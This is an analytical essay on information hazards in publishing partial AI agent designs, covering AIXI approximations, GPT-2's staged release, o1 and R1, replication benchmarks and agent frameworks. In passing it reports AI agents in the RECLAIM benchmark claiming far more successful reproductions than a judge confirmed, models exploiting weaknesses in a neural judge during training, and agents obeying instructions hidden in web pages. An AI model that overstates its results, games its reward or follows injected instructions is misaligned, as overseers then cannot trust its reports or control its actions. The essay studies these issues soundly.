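The agent equalled or beat two older learning agents on all these tests. A harder test was a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought this version of the agent couldn't realistically be expected to handle real images or sound, because its trees would need far too much experience. They described its limits fairly, and the agent is now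 mainly of historical interest.

Veness and colleagues' comparison with the older agents also shows what code can add to a written description. Active-LZ had a complete specification with only two settings to choose, and they could reproduce its published results. U-Tree was more of a general framework and had no public code, so they had to decide how far back the agent should look, how often it should revise its model and which statistical thresholds to use, and then tune several settings for each problem. They released code for all three agents, but someone who runs it for the first time gets an agent with no experience. The trained parameters of their own agent are the counts in its trees, and it needed the counts from five million turns to play poker well.

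Others could then work on one component at a time. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) generalises the learning component to use logical descriptions of a situation as well as recent bits. This makes it easier to give the agent background knowledge.

### What the ideal itself omits

AIXI would be incomplete as a design even if someone could compute it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change, as any real agent does.

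Emmy has no clear boundary between her inputs and outputs. The world may contain copies of her, which makes it hard to say what her decision controls. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and the true hypothesis may not be among those she considers. She can improve herself or build a more capable successor, but she needs a way to be sure that the result will still pursue her goals. Because she is made of parts, one part may work against the others.

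A simple case shows how hard it is to remove Alexei's advantages. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it knows its own source code. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10.

If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", it would take the 5 and get 5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The agent can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true, so by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

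AIXI doesn't have this problem because it isn't part of the environment it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they use it partly as a foil, but they also want to understand agents like Emmy as well as they feel they understand Alexei. Their survey lists missing parts and explains why the obvious ways to supply them fail.

### Where the work stands

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to supply one of these parts in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The paper comes mostly from Google, and Hutter is a coauthor. AIXI predicts what it will observe after each action it might take, whereas the paper's agents also predict their own actions. Their hypotheses are about whole "universes" that include the agent.

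This matters when an agent meets others like it. Suppose two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Classical game theory recommends betrayal. An agent that predicts itself can treat its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, and so it cooperates.

Such predictions are reliable only if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a requirement known as the *grain of truth* condition. This is difficult to meet because the true universe includes other agents that are predicting this one. Meulemans and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. They prove that their agents meet the condition. But these agents are ideals that weigh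 all computable universes, so the paper fills a gap in the top layer without providing anything one could simply run.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI so that it can pursue a wider class of goals than maximising the sum of its rewards.

In July 2026, Hutter's doctoral student Cole Wyeth helped launch AIXI Labs, a non-profit that aims to turn this theory into safety methods for agents built on large language models. It has a core team of three, with Hutter as research director. Its announcement lists open questions, including how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve, and how limits on computing power affect the preference for simple hypotheses.

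### Why the hazard of one part depends on the others

A small constructed model shows how the hazard of publishing one part of a design depends on the rest. Suppose a dangerous system needs three parts, A, B and C, that outsiders don't have. In any given year they have a 0.5 chance of finding A, a 0.5 chance of finding B and a 0.1 chance of finding C, and these chances are independent. The chance that they find all three within the year is

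0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025

| Published | Chance of a complete design | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.025 | |
| A | 0.05 | 2 times |
| C | 0.25 | 10 times |
| A and B | 0.1 | 4 times |
| A and C | 0.5 | 20 times |

Publishing a part multiplies the chance that someone completes the design by one divided by the chance of finding that part without publication, whatever else is public. This quantifies the remark by Lewis and colleagues that the most hazardous piece of a puzzle is the hardest to find. But the amount added to the probability depends on which other parts are public. Publishing A adds 0.025 if C is missing and 0.25 if C is already public. The person who publishes A may have no control over this, since someone else can publish C later.

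The model covers a single year, but outsiders keep what they find. After five years without any publication, they have A with probability 0.97, B with probability 0.97, C with probability 0.41, and all three with probability 0.38. Publishing A at the start would raise the probability of having all three only to 0.40, because outsiders would probably have found A anyway. Publishing C at the start would raise it to 0.94.

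Independence is another doubtful assumption. If anyone clever enough to find A also always finds B, the chance is already 0.05 before A is published, and publishing A alone doesn't increase it. But A may contain clues to B. If reading A raised the chance of finding B from 0.5 to 0.8, publishing it would more than triple the original chance instead of doubling it.

The model also assumes that someone who has all the parts has a working system. The history of the AIXI approximation suggests that assembly can be a missing part too, and it may be the hardest one. Hutter's theory, context tree weighting and the original tree search were all in print by 2006, but Veness and colleagues still had to extend both algorithms and work out how to combine them.

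Finally, some parts may be unnecessary. If the system works without C, anyone who realises this needs only A and B, so the chance was already 0.25. People who kept C secret and published A because it seemed harmless would have doubled the chance to 0.5. The whole design may also fail. If it has a 1 in 5 chance of working, publishing C raises the chance of a working system from 0.005 to 0.05. That is still a tenfold increase, but the added risk is a fifth of what it would be if the design were certain to work.

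### Does agent theory help anyone build capable systems?

Experts on AIXI disagree about whether it is useful for building things. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (Wyeth, 2026) gives some reasons to think it is. Shane Legg studied AIXI before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine-learning researcher, has recommended the related field of algorithmic information theory for understanding how learned systems generalise. The startup Q Labs explicitly cites Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction inside AIXI, as its motivation. Wyeth conjectures that machine-learning researchers who are enthusiastic about AIXI often become very successful.

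This is fairly weak evidence. Capable people may be drawn to an elegant theory without using it in their work, and nobody has counted the enthusiasts who didn't succeed. Wyeth warns that his career gives him an incentive to think well of AIXI. The 2009 agent is more direct evidence, because its designers based its structure on the theory and it worked, though only on small problems.

The sceptical view appears in the discussion of another of his posts, *We are confused about agency*. A commenter who seems to be Wyeth suggests that people can probably build a self-improving system "with very little theory" by continuing with current machine learning, and adds that self-improving systems derived from theory tend to be impractical by comparison. Another participant replies that the standard theory has so many anomalies that a much better one is probably waiting to be found, as in physics before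 Einstein. Wyeth doubts this because he sees no reason to expect a single elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. If the other participant is right, past experience is a poor guide to how useful a future theory would be.

A related dispute is whether AIXI describes the systems that people build. AIXI Labs believes that agents which keep learning over long periods come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though it says this claim needs more rigour. A commenter on its announcement objects that AIXI's goal is to maximise reward, whereas developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want. They have therefore settled on pretraining followed by short, closely supervised tasks, which is a different problem from the one AIXI solves. Wyeth's March post concedes that, although a pretrained network is quite close to AIXI's world model, further training on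 rewards produces behaviour without a separate planner that anyone could inspect or replace.

Another commenter asked the lab what it would do if it discovered something that made such agents more capable. Someone replying for the lab said the concern was "not entirely unfounded", but that the only alignment research truly safe from it is research that does nothing useful. They also argued that in practice engineers usually achieve a capability before theorists explain it. According to the announcement, advanced AI will probably arrive too soon for the lab's work to speed it up.

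If the sceptics are right, outsiders have another way to build a capable system, so publishing theory matters less. Suppose outsiders in the three-part model also have a separate 0.3 chance each year of succeeding through ordinary machine learning. Their total chance each year is then about 0.32 if nothing is published and 0.475 if C is published. Publishing C therefore makes success about 1.5 times as likely, compared with ten times as likely without the machine learning route.

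However, the two routes may not be separate. One commenter proposed rebuilding the 2009 agent around a large language model, and the lab replied that it already called roughly that idea "MC-AIXI-LLM". The commenter didn't expect the result to be superintelligent. But if progress in machine learning makes a missing part easier to find, the other parts become more hazardous to publish. If the chance of finding C rose from 0.1 to 0.5, publishing A would add 0.125 to the chance of a complete design, five times as much as before.

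## Data hazards and idea hazards in partial agent designs

Most of an AI system is data in Bostrom's sense, because it is specific and detailed. This data includes the trained parameters (*weights*), the training dataset, the full code, and the *hyperparameters*, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how much each example should change the weights. A training principle, such as "reward the system only when its final answer is correct", is an idea, and so is an architectural insight, such as averaging the predictions of many simple models instead of choosing one of them.

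Data and ideas tend to help different people. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can often download and run a set of weights but can do very little with a training principle, while a well-equipped laboratory may need only the principle.

### The deletion test

Bostrom's example of a well-prepared developer who needs only the idea suggests a way to classify part of a design. We can ask whether a competent team could recreate the details from the general idea alone, and how many resources they would need. If they would need few, most of the hazard comes from the idea, and keeping the details secret gives little protection. If they would need a great many, most of the hazard comes from the data.

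"What remains" has to include everything else that is public, such as other people's code for a similar system. The team also needs only a system that works well enough to do the harm in question, which may be much easier to build than an exact copy.

Suppose it costs $50,000 to recreate the details. The idea is enough for a team that can spend $100,000, but someone with $1,000 needs the data. If the cost later falls to $500, the idea is enough for both, although nobody has published anything new about the design. So the result of the test depends on the team and the date.

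For Veness and colleagues, for example, the details of Active-LZ were easier to recreate than those of U-Tree.

Better-documented cases come from language models. These are not agents by themselves, but many agents now use them as components.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI worried that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, so it withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it.

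OpenAI had therefore held back most of the data and published the idea, which was fairly simple: make its previous model, GPT, more than ten times larger and train it on more than ten times as much text. OpenAI even explained in the announcement that it had chosen web pages linked to on the discussion site Reddit, where the link had received at least three "karma" points from other users.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations might do so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model nine months after the announcement.

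By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size replication, including the weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience of language modelling, and estimate that the computing cost about $50,000, though Google provided it through a research programme.

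The students started from the public code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its hyperparameters. They rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links. OpenAI had said very little about how it cleaned the text, and the students could not reach its researchers despite several attempts, so they made up their own rules. They threw out documents shorter than 128 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the shortest documents in a sample OpenAI later released had 40. Despite such differences, the new model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

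Many of the details that OpenAI withheld therefore mattered little, because a reasonable guess worked nearly as well. The replication also became a source of data for others. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the students' dataset almost 500,000 times a month.

However, the students had Grover's code as well as OpenAI's paper. Without the code they would have needed more time, and perhaps more experience. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who also tried to replicate GPT-2, admitted in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that his version of the smallest model was weaker than the original. He planned to release a full-size model on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but Solaiman and colleagues report that he changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

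Withholding the weights delayed the public release of a full-size version by about six months, and most people who might have wanted to misuse one couldn't have trained it themselves. Solaiman and colleagues think the staged release mainly affected people with low or moderate skills and resources. They found little evidence that such people had serious plans to misuse the model, though they couldn't rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals. They also concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions.

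By the end, withholding the full GPT-2 model also offered less protection. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91 and the version released in August scored 6.72. OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason for releasing the full model.

Recreating GPT-2's weights has since become much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 at 2019 prices. In January 2026 he could train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a standard set of tests in about three hours, for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 600, or about 2.5 each year. The weights were a data hazard in 2019 with respect to anyone who couldn't raise tens of thousands of dollars, but keeping them secret today would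 protect very little.

### A one-line prompt

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., May 2022) showed that large language models reason much better if the user adds "Let's think step by step" before the answer. The model then writes out its reasoning before it reaches a conclusion. The added line raised one OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

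The same line also helped with logic puzzles, questions about dates, and tasks such as tracking shuffled objects. Unlike earlier methods, it didn't require people to write worked examples for each kind of problem.

If we apply the deletion test here by removing the exact words and keeping the idea that a model should reason before it answers, anyone could still write a similar line in a minute and see whether it helped. The idea is therefore practically the whole specification, and there is no separate data hazard to withhold.

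However, the line works only with a large model that somebody has already trained at great expense, and Kojima and colleagues suggest that it draws on abilities the model already had. Anyone with access to such a model gained the benefit immediately. In the three-part example from the previous section, the line would be a missing part that people could add for free once they knew about it, because the expensive parts were already in place.

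### o1 and R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced a model called o1 and released a preview of it. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 did about as well as the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. It was also more accurate than people with PhDs on a test of physics, biology and chemistry.

OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1. It said it had used large-scale *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards, to improve the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* also quotes OpenAI as saying that o1 improved with more of this training and more time to think. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that observers thought the model had learned from step-by-step reasoning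 written by people.

About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model called R1 and an account of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning or instructions on how to do it. DeepSeek took a language model it had already trained and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as those in mathematics. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the right format.

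For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method then compared each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added more training stages, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

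OpenAI withheld o1's weights and most of its method, but a strong reasoning model still appeared elsewhere within about four months. Keeping the details secret wasn't enough to prevent that. However, the timing alone doesn't show that the announcement of o1 caused it, so this case doesn't prove that a demonstration can be an idea hazard.

A demonstration can change what is worth trying. Suppose a project costs 10 and brings in 30 if a certain approach works. A team that gives the approach a 20% chance expects to bring in only 6, so it doesn't start. If another company's success raises its estimate to 90%, it expects 27 and goes ahead. A team that already gave the approach a 50% chance expected 15 and would have started anyway.

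DeepSeek could have been like either team. Its researchers had published the method of comparing answers within a group in early 2024, months before o1, which is some evidence that it was already heading in this direction. Work on step-by-step prompting was also public. But DeepSeek might have put much less money and effort into the approach if it hadn't seen how well o1 performed. A dated record of its plans from before 12 September would help settle the question. In cases like this, a developer could also copy from another model's outputs, which is different from learning that something is possible.

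The o1 announcement gave hints about the method as well as results. It named reinforcement learning and chain of thought, and it said that more training and more thinking time both helped. These hints narrow the search considerably, so even if o1 did speed up R1's development, it would be hard to tell how much was due to the results and how much to the hints.

The observers guessed that o1 had relied on human examples, but R1-Zero worked without them. If the guess was right, there were at least two ways to build a strong reasoning model. If it was wrong, the observers had failed to infer OpenAI's method from its results. Either way, the case suggests that people may not be able to tell from a demonstration which methods would work. A developer estimating others' chances of success therefore has to consider every method that would work, including ones the developer hasn't thought of.

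### When a few lines are the whole design

The formula for comparing a group of answers fits on one line, and an engineer who knows reinforcement learning could turn it into code fairly quickly, so it is both an idea and nearly a full specification. The same is true of some heuristics in the AIXI approximation, such as the rule for estimating the next bit from the number of zeros and ones so far.

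Brevity alone doesn't make a specification dangerous. The AIXI equation also fits on one line, but nobody can run it, and it has no code to delete.

Details can also be as short as ideas. DeepSeek found that training depended heavily on the *clip ratio*, a hyperparameter that limits how much one update can change the model. Setting it too low discards much of the information in the answers and hurts performance, while setting it too high may make training unstable. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and performance jumped.

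Each of these settings is a single number, and therefore data, but it can be expensive to find. Suppose a team would need 20 trial runs at $10,000 each to find a setting that works. If somebody publishes the right value, the team needs only one run and saves $190,000. A person could also pass on this value in conversation, unlike a dataset or a set of weights. People often assume that data is bulky and ideas are cheap to develop, but whether information is data or an idea is a poor guide to how easily it leaks or how much work it saves.

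DeepSeek's advice against using a neural network to judge the answers to reasoning problems is harder to classify. DeepSeek avoided this because the model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge during large-scale training. This is a general principle that could save another team a failed project, so it is an idea. But it is much more specific than "use reinforcement learning", and somebody who knew only the broader idea might take months to discover it. There seems to be a continuous range between the broadest idea and the last line of code, and the result of the deletion test depends on where one starts deleting.

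### What AI agents can fill in

The cost in the deletion test includes the work of turning a description into a running system. AI agents can now do some of this work, which makes a published idea more useful to people without engineers.

In PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41% under comparable conditions. These results are now fairly dated because agents have improved a great deal.

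A newer benchmark, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the deletion test. It uses one numerical result from each of 100 papers from a major 2025 machine-learning conference. Four agents tried to reproduce each result from the paper and whatever its authors had released. A separate language model judged whether each attempt succeeded from the run's logs and outputs instead of the agent's own report.

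| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the released system | 41% (14 of 34 papers) |
| Code and data | Train the model | 27% (9 of 33) |
| No code, though the datasets were public | Write the method from the paper's description | 15% (5 of 33) |

The agents succeed less often when more of the details are missing. But the three rows contain different papers, which may differ in other ways. For example, authors who release no code may also write papers that are harder to follow. For the strongest agent overall, the gap between the first row and the last is statistically fairly clear, but the gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent only once per paper, and they left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The figures may therefore underestimate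 what the best available agents can do.

The standard for success is also stricter than a misuser would need. An agent had to match the published number within a set tolerance, but somebody who wants a working system may not care whether it is slightly worse than the original. When the agents had to train a model themselves, the best two got at least a partial result on about two thirds of the papers, although neither fully succeeded on more than 27%.

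An attempt cost about $12 on average, including the computing, so a patient user could afford many. But repeated attempts at the same paper might well fail for the same reason, and the user would need to know which attempt had worked. The agents claimed success 128 times, but the judge confirmed only 73 successes. One agent claimed 43 successes and achieved 10. A user who can't check the work might easily end up with a system that doesn't do what the agent claims.

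How an agent gets the details also matters. The preprint *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports twelve runs on four papers, three of which date from 2016 or 2017. An agent may have learned such well-known methods during training, so it could still know details that had been deleted from the paper. To check for a related problem in social science, Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents anonymous data and code and asked them to identify the paper. The agents rarely could, which suggests that they mostly worked from the materials rather than from memory, though they may still have had some exposure during training. A recent idea that nobody has implemented in public is a fairer test of whether an agent can fill in the details.

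Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and withheld the original researchers' approach as well as the details. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, extra money for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

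The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed approaches much like those of the original researchers but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the experiments.

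Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and they had spent months on their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They repeated the experiment on one paper with a different model and software and got similar results, and they plan to test newer models.

Together, these experiments suggest that agents have reduced the effort of routine engineering more than the effort of judging whether an approach deserves more work. Publishing a broad research question gives someone with such an agent fairly little help, but publishing a specific idea with evidence that it works helps much more, because the agent no longer has to decide whether to give up on it.

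### Know-how and computing power

Some people would object that an idea is still a long way from a working system, because building the system also takes computing power and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire through experience and seldom write down.

There is good evidence that tacit knowledge matters. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a human researcher tried to replicate 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, and the published descriptions of the other 93 evidently weren't enough for him.

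The agents in *RECLAIM* also failed on most of the papers for which they had the code, the data and the weights, so missing information can't have been the main obstacle there. Their most common mistake, in 63 of 400 cases, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. In the successful runs, the agents usually tested any component they had to rebuild against a published figure before spending much computing time on it, as an experienced engineer would probably do without being told.

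But this kind of know-how can spread too. The habit of checking each component takes one sentence to describe, and once written down it is no longer tacit. The mistake was also less common among the two stronger agents than the two weaker ones. Other mistakes, such as measuring the wrong version of a released model, were no less common among the stronger agents, so better agents won't necessarily remove every gap.

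Computing power is a different kind of barrier. It hardly mattered in *RECLAIM*, where unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their computing budgets on average, but Salunkhe and colleagues had chosen experiments that needed at most 96 hours on a high-end chip, which would cost $192 at the price they assume. Training R1-Zero required more than 5 million sampled answers, many of them very long, and a large model that DeepSeek had already trained. Two students with a good description of the method couldn't have repeated that training for $50,000.

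AI agents would make a large difference to the deletion test when engineering is most of a design's cost. If a design needs $60,000 of engineering and $10,000 of computing, and agents can do the engineering for $1,000, the total falls from $70,000 to $11,000. If the same design needs $10 million of computing, the total falls by less than 1%. Agents therefore bring an idea much closer to a working system when the system is small, or when somebody has already paid for the expensive part and released it, as in the extreme case of the one-line prompt.

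Large systems need computing power that only some organisations have, which limits who can use an idea. A training principle may still be a serious idea hazard because those organisations can use it. DeepSeek was one of them when OpenAI announced o1, though this does not show what effect the announcement had.

The barrier also falls over time. If costs fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, as they did for GPT-2, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in five years and $50,000 in a little over eight. This estimate is rough at best, since it extrapolates from one small model to much larger ones.

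GPT-2 became cheaper to train partly because chips became cheaper and faster and partly, according to Karpathy, because the training method improved. Many of those improvements came from a public project that tries to train such models as fast as possible. Publishing an idea about efficient training can therefore reduce the computing power needed to use other ideas that are already public, including ones that seemed safe to publish because hardly anyone could afford to use them.

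## Attention hazards and template hazards in partial agent designs

Most ideas about how to build agents are already public. A developer trying to build a better agent often has plenty of ideas but no good way of telling which will work. Pointing to a promising idea can therefore be hazardous, even if everybody in the field has heard of it.

### Attention as help with search

Suppose the literature contains 100 research directions, exactly one of which works, and a team needs a month to test each. If the team tries them in random order, the right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so the expected length of the search is

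(1 + 2 + … + 100) / 100 = 50.5 months

If a remark in a paper narrows the field to ten directions, the expected search falls to 5.5 months. The remark saves the team 45 months on average, even though it adds no new direction.

The hint doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose the right direction is among the ten with probability 0.8. The team tries those first and goes on to the other 90 only if they all fail, which gives an expected search of

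0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × (10 + 45.5) = 15.5 months

A wrong hint costs the team only five months, while a right one saves it 45.

The hint's value depends on how many tests a team can run and how quickly. A team that can pay for only 12 months of tests has a 12% chance of success without the hint and is certain to succeed with a reliable one. A company that can test all 100 directions at once finds the answer in a month either way, so the hint saves it only the cost of 90 tests. If AI agents could do each test in a day, the hint would save 45 days instead of 45 months.

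Bostrom argues that discussing an idea can do further harm even when the idea is already public, because each discussion makes it more noticeable. He suggests that the "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much potential it has.

### Warnings that name a known route

A safety researcher may have to draw attention to an idea to warn people about it. For example, she might write that agents which keep learning after their release will probably outperform others, and that developers should first find a way to check what such agents have learned. Continual learning is well known, but she singles it out from many other ideas as promising and neglected.

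Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on how many developers would have taken that route anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some developer will take it in the next few years, and a 60% chance that this developer will skip the precaution, so the chance of an unprotected system is 6%. If the paper raises the chance of someone taking the route to 15% but cuts the chance of skipping the precaution to 30%, the chance of an unprotected system falls to 4.5%. But if almost nobody was considering the route, and the paper raises the chance of someone taking it from 2% to 10%, the chance of an unprotected system rises from 1.2% to 3%, even with the same drop in the chance of skipping the precaution.

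In this model, the warning helps if it reduces carelessness by a larger factor than it increases interest. A warning that offers no precaution can help only by reducing interest. Real researchers won't know these figures, and they may overestimate how many people listen to the safety advice in a paper and underestimate how many notice the rest. Bostrom expresses a hope more than a finding when he writes that "one likes to believe" that investigating a risk tends on balance to reduce it.

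### Bans and silence

Concealing an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom argues that an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. The attempted ban on *Spycatcher* drew readers to a book that Bostrom thought dull. A developer who pursues a suppressed idea may likewise find it worthless, but if the idea is useful, the suppression will have helped the developer find it sooner.

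Silence can have the same effect. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. In 1942 Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to the discovery and noticed that American physicists, who had agreed to withhold such papers, had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

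Flerov already understood how fission might power a bomb. He inferred from the silence that capable people thought the possibility worth hiding, but it gave him neither the idea nor any data. It is hard to say how much difference his letter made, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the subject and the government had other reasons to act.

A gap in the literature is informative only if readers expected papers to fill it. Suppose a reader expects eight papers on a topic in a certain period, and papers appear independently of one another. The chance of seeing none by luck is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. If the reader expects only one paper, the chance is 37%, and he can conclude very little. Fission was a busy field in 1940 and included famous physicists, so the gap was conspicuous. Few people publish on the theory of ideal agents, so nobody would infer much from a year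 with few papers. But if a company has always explained how it trains its models and then says nothing about its latest one, as OpenAI largely did with o1, competitors will wonder why.

### "I have a heuristic that I will not publish"

Someone who announces that she is withholding a heuristic reveals, perhaps without realising it, that she believes a useful shortcut exists, that she considers it important enough to hide, and probably that it is simple enough for others to use. Readers who know her work can also guess which problem it solves. In the search example, reading her earlier papers might narrow the 100 directions to ten.

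How much readers should believe depends on how often people say such things without having anything to hide. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that she has found a useful shortcut. If she has, she would announce it half the time. If she hasn't, there is a 5% chance that she would make the same announcement, perhaps because she is mistaken or wants to impress people. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the shortcut exists rises to

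(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.53

If a careful researcher would make a false announcement only 1% of the time, the probability that the announcement is true is 0.85. If a crank would make a false announcement half the time, the probability stays at 0.1. The same announcement is therefore more hazardous when it comes from somebody with a good reputation, who is also most likely to withhold something for good reasons.

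Answering questions about the heuristic increases the hazard. Each honest yes or no can halve the number of possible directions, so seven such answers are enough to single out one direction among 100. A researcher who always says "I don't discuss unpublished work" reveals much less, because she would say it whether or not she had found anything.

The announcement fits more than one of Bostrom's modes, depending on the reader. It is an attention hazard for a reader who already knows the possible shortcuts and now has a reason to try them, and an idea hazard for one who had assumed that no shortcut existed, since it suggests that the problem is solvable. A working demonstration would be much stronger evidence of this, because readers wouldn't have to take anyone's word for it.

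Some of what readers learn is about the speaker, which is a signalling hazard. She may look responsible, or she may look like one of the crackpots who claim to have a secret they can't reveal. If people believe her, they may also try to hire her, press her for details or break into her computer. The modes overlap because readers use what they learn about her to judge whether the heuristic is real. If she made the announcement to gain status, she gains it only to the extent that people believe her, and that belief also makes them search for the heuristic.

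### Agent frameworks as templates

People can learn how to build a system from a working example, even if its developer explains nothing. Bostrom describes a firm whose competitors imitate its processes or organisation. Agent frameworks are another good example. These programs turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run commands. The model names a tool to use, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

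In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Code, a framework that lets its model Claude read, edit and run a programmer's files from the command line. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Anthropic did not publish Claude Code as open source, but anyone who used it could see how it divided a task, when it asked for permission and what it did after a failed test. A competent engineer could imitate much of this without access to the code.

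Similarity doesn't prove imitation, though, because public projects had been running language models in loops since at least 2023, and teams facing the same problem often arrive at the same design. OpenAI and Google also published the code of their tools, so anyone who built on that code was using data as well as a template.

Copying is easier to show when the originator invites it. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data sources, and OpenAI and Google said the following spring that they would support it. Most developers would see this as a benefit, because a tool written once then works with many agents. But a widely copied template also spreads its weaknesses. If the template makes it easy for an agent to follow instructions hidden in a web page, many agents will share that flaw.

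An agent framework specifies how the parts of a design fit together but does not include the trained parameters. It may therefore be the last missing part for anyone who can already use a capable model. It is also likely to become more useful without further publication, because the same loop does more with a better model.

### Distillation

*Distillation* copies a model's behaviour. A developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers until it responds in much the same way. The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters, code or training data, and may not know how the teacher learned its abilities.

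According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models that other companies had released. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained a model of the same size directly by reinforcement learning, it solved 47.0%. For a developer with limited resources, imitating a strong model may work better than repeating the training that produced it.

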